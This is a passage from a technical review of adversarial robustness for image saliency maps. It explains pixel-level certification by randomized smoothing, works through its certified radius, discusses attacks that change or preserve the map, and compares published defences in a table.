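Earlier certificates, such as the one in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, guarantee a minimum overlap between the top pixels of two maps. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and compute a map for each noisy copy.
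2. In each map, mark the top *K*% of pixels as 1 and the others as 0.
3. If a pixel is 1 with a probability above a threshold τ, certify it as important. If it is 0 with a probability above τ, certify it as unimportant. Otherwise, abstain.

A certified pixel keeps its status for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The method needs only the maps, so it works with any saliency generator.

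If pixels run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and τ is 0.75, then *R* is about 0.17. This covers a change of 43 levels out of 255 to one colour value. If the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, *R* covers only about a ninth of a level per value. An attack that shifts every value by 8 levels makes a change of length 12.2. Certifying against it at the same τ would take noise with a standard deviation of about 18, which would obliterate the picture. Such a certificate therefore covers far smaller changes than those made by most of the attacks on photographs.

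The guarantee also covers only the smoothed black-and-white map, so the original map may still change. It has a small chance of being wrong, because a computer has to estimate the probabilities from samples.

A saliency method that always marked the same pixels would have every one of them certified as stable. Anani and colleagues therefore also tested whether the certified pixels fall on the right picture in a grid of several, and whether deleting them lowers the model's confidence. Of the 12 saliency methods they compared on five ImageNet networks, layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE gave the best balance. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

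### Stable maps can help an attacker

The certificate for a saliency map does not constrain the model's prediction. If a change smaller than *R* makes the model mislabel the image, the certificate still holds for the certified pixels. The guarantee that stops attacks on the map therefore also preserves much of the map for an attacker who wants to change only the prediction.

The same smoothing technique can close this gap by certifying the label as well. If the most likely class has a probability of at least *p_A* under the noise, and every other class at most *p_B*, the smoothed classifier keeps its label within

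$$R_{label} = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right)$$

With σ = 0.25, *p_A* = 0.8 and *p_B* = 0.1, this is about 0.27. If a system displayed both the smoothed label and the smoothed map from the earlier example, perturbations of length up to 0.17 could not make the label wrong or change the certified pixels.

The same conflict arises in training. AID trains a generator to change its map after a tiny alteration to the image, while R2ET trains a predictor to keep the map steady. A combined rule could reward a steady map while the label holds and a different map when the label flips, but a smooth generator can't change its map abruptly at the boundary between two classes. The map would have to change quickly on both sides, which would leave images near the boundary open to map-changing attacks. Training the predictor to keep its boundaries away from the images eases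 the conflict, because alterations within the attacker's budget then can't produce a wrong label for the map to reveal.

None of these defences has results against both attacks:

| Defence | Map-changing attack | Map-preserving attack | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID | Not tested | ADV² failed, on RTS only | Apparently, but with the attack used in training |
| Ensemble of generators | Not tested | Not tested | Only proposed |
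| RelEx | Direct attacks failed; transferred ones tested | Only attacks that ignored the map | Yes, but without a nested search |
| Softplus, curvature penalty, R2ET | Tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Gradient penalty | Not tested | Only attacks that ignored the map | Yes, for the label |
| Adversarial training on skin lesions | Not tested | Not tested | No attack on the maps |
| Pixel certificates | Covers every change within *R* | Doesn't prevent it | Holds regardless |

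The missing test matters most for curvature penalties, because they could make some map-preserving attacks easier. A penalty on curvature alone still allows the steep, steady slopes that help an attacker reverse a finding on a chest radiograph. The same penalty should hinder ADV² on ImageNet, because the attacker there needs the gradient to change. Running both attacks on networks with and without the penalty would show whether it helps one and hinders the other.
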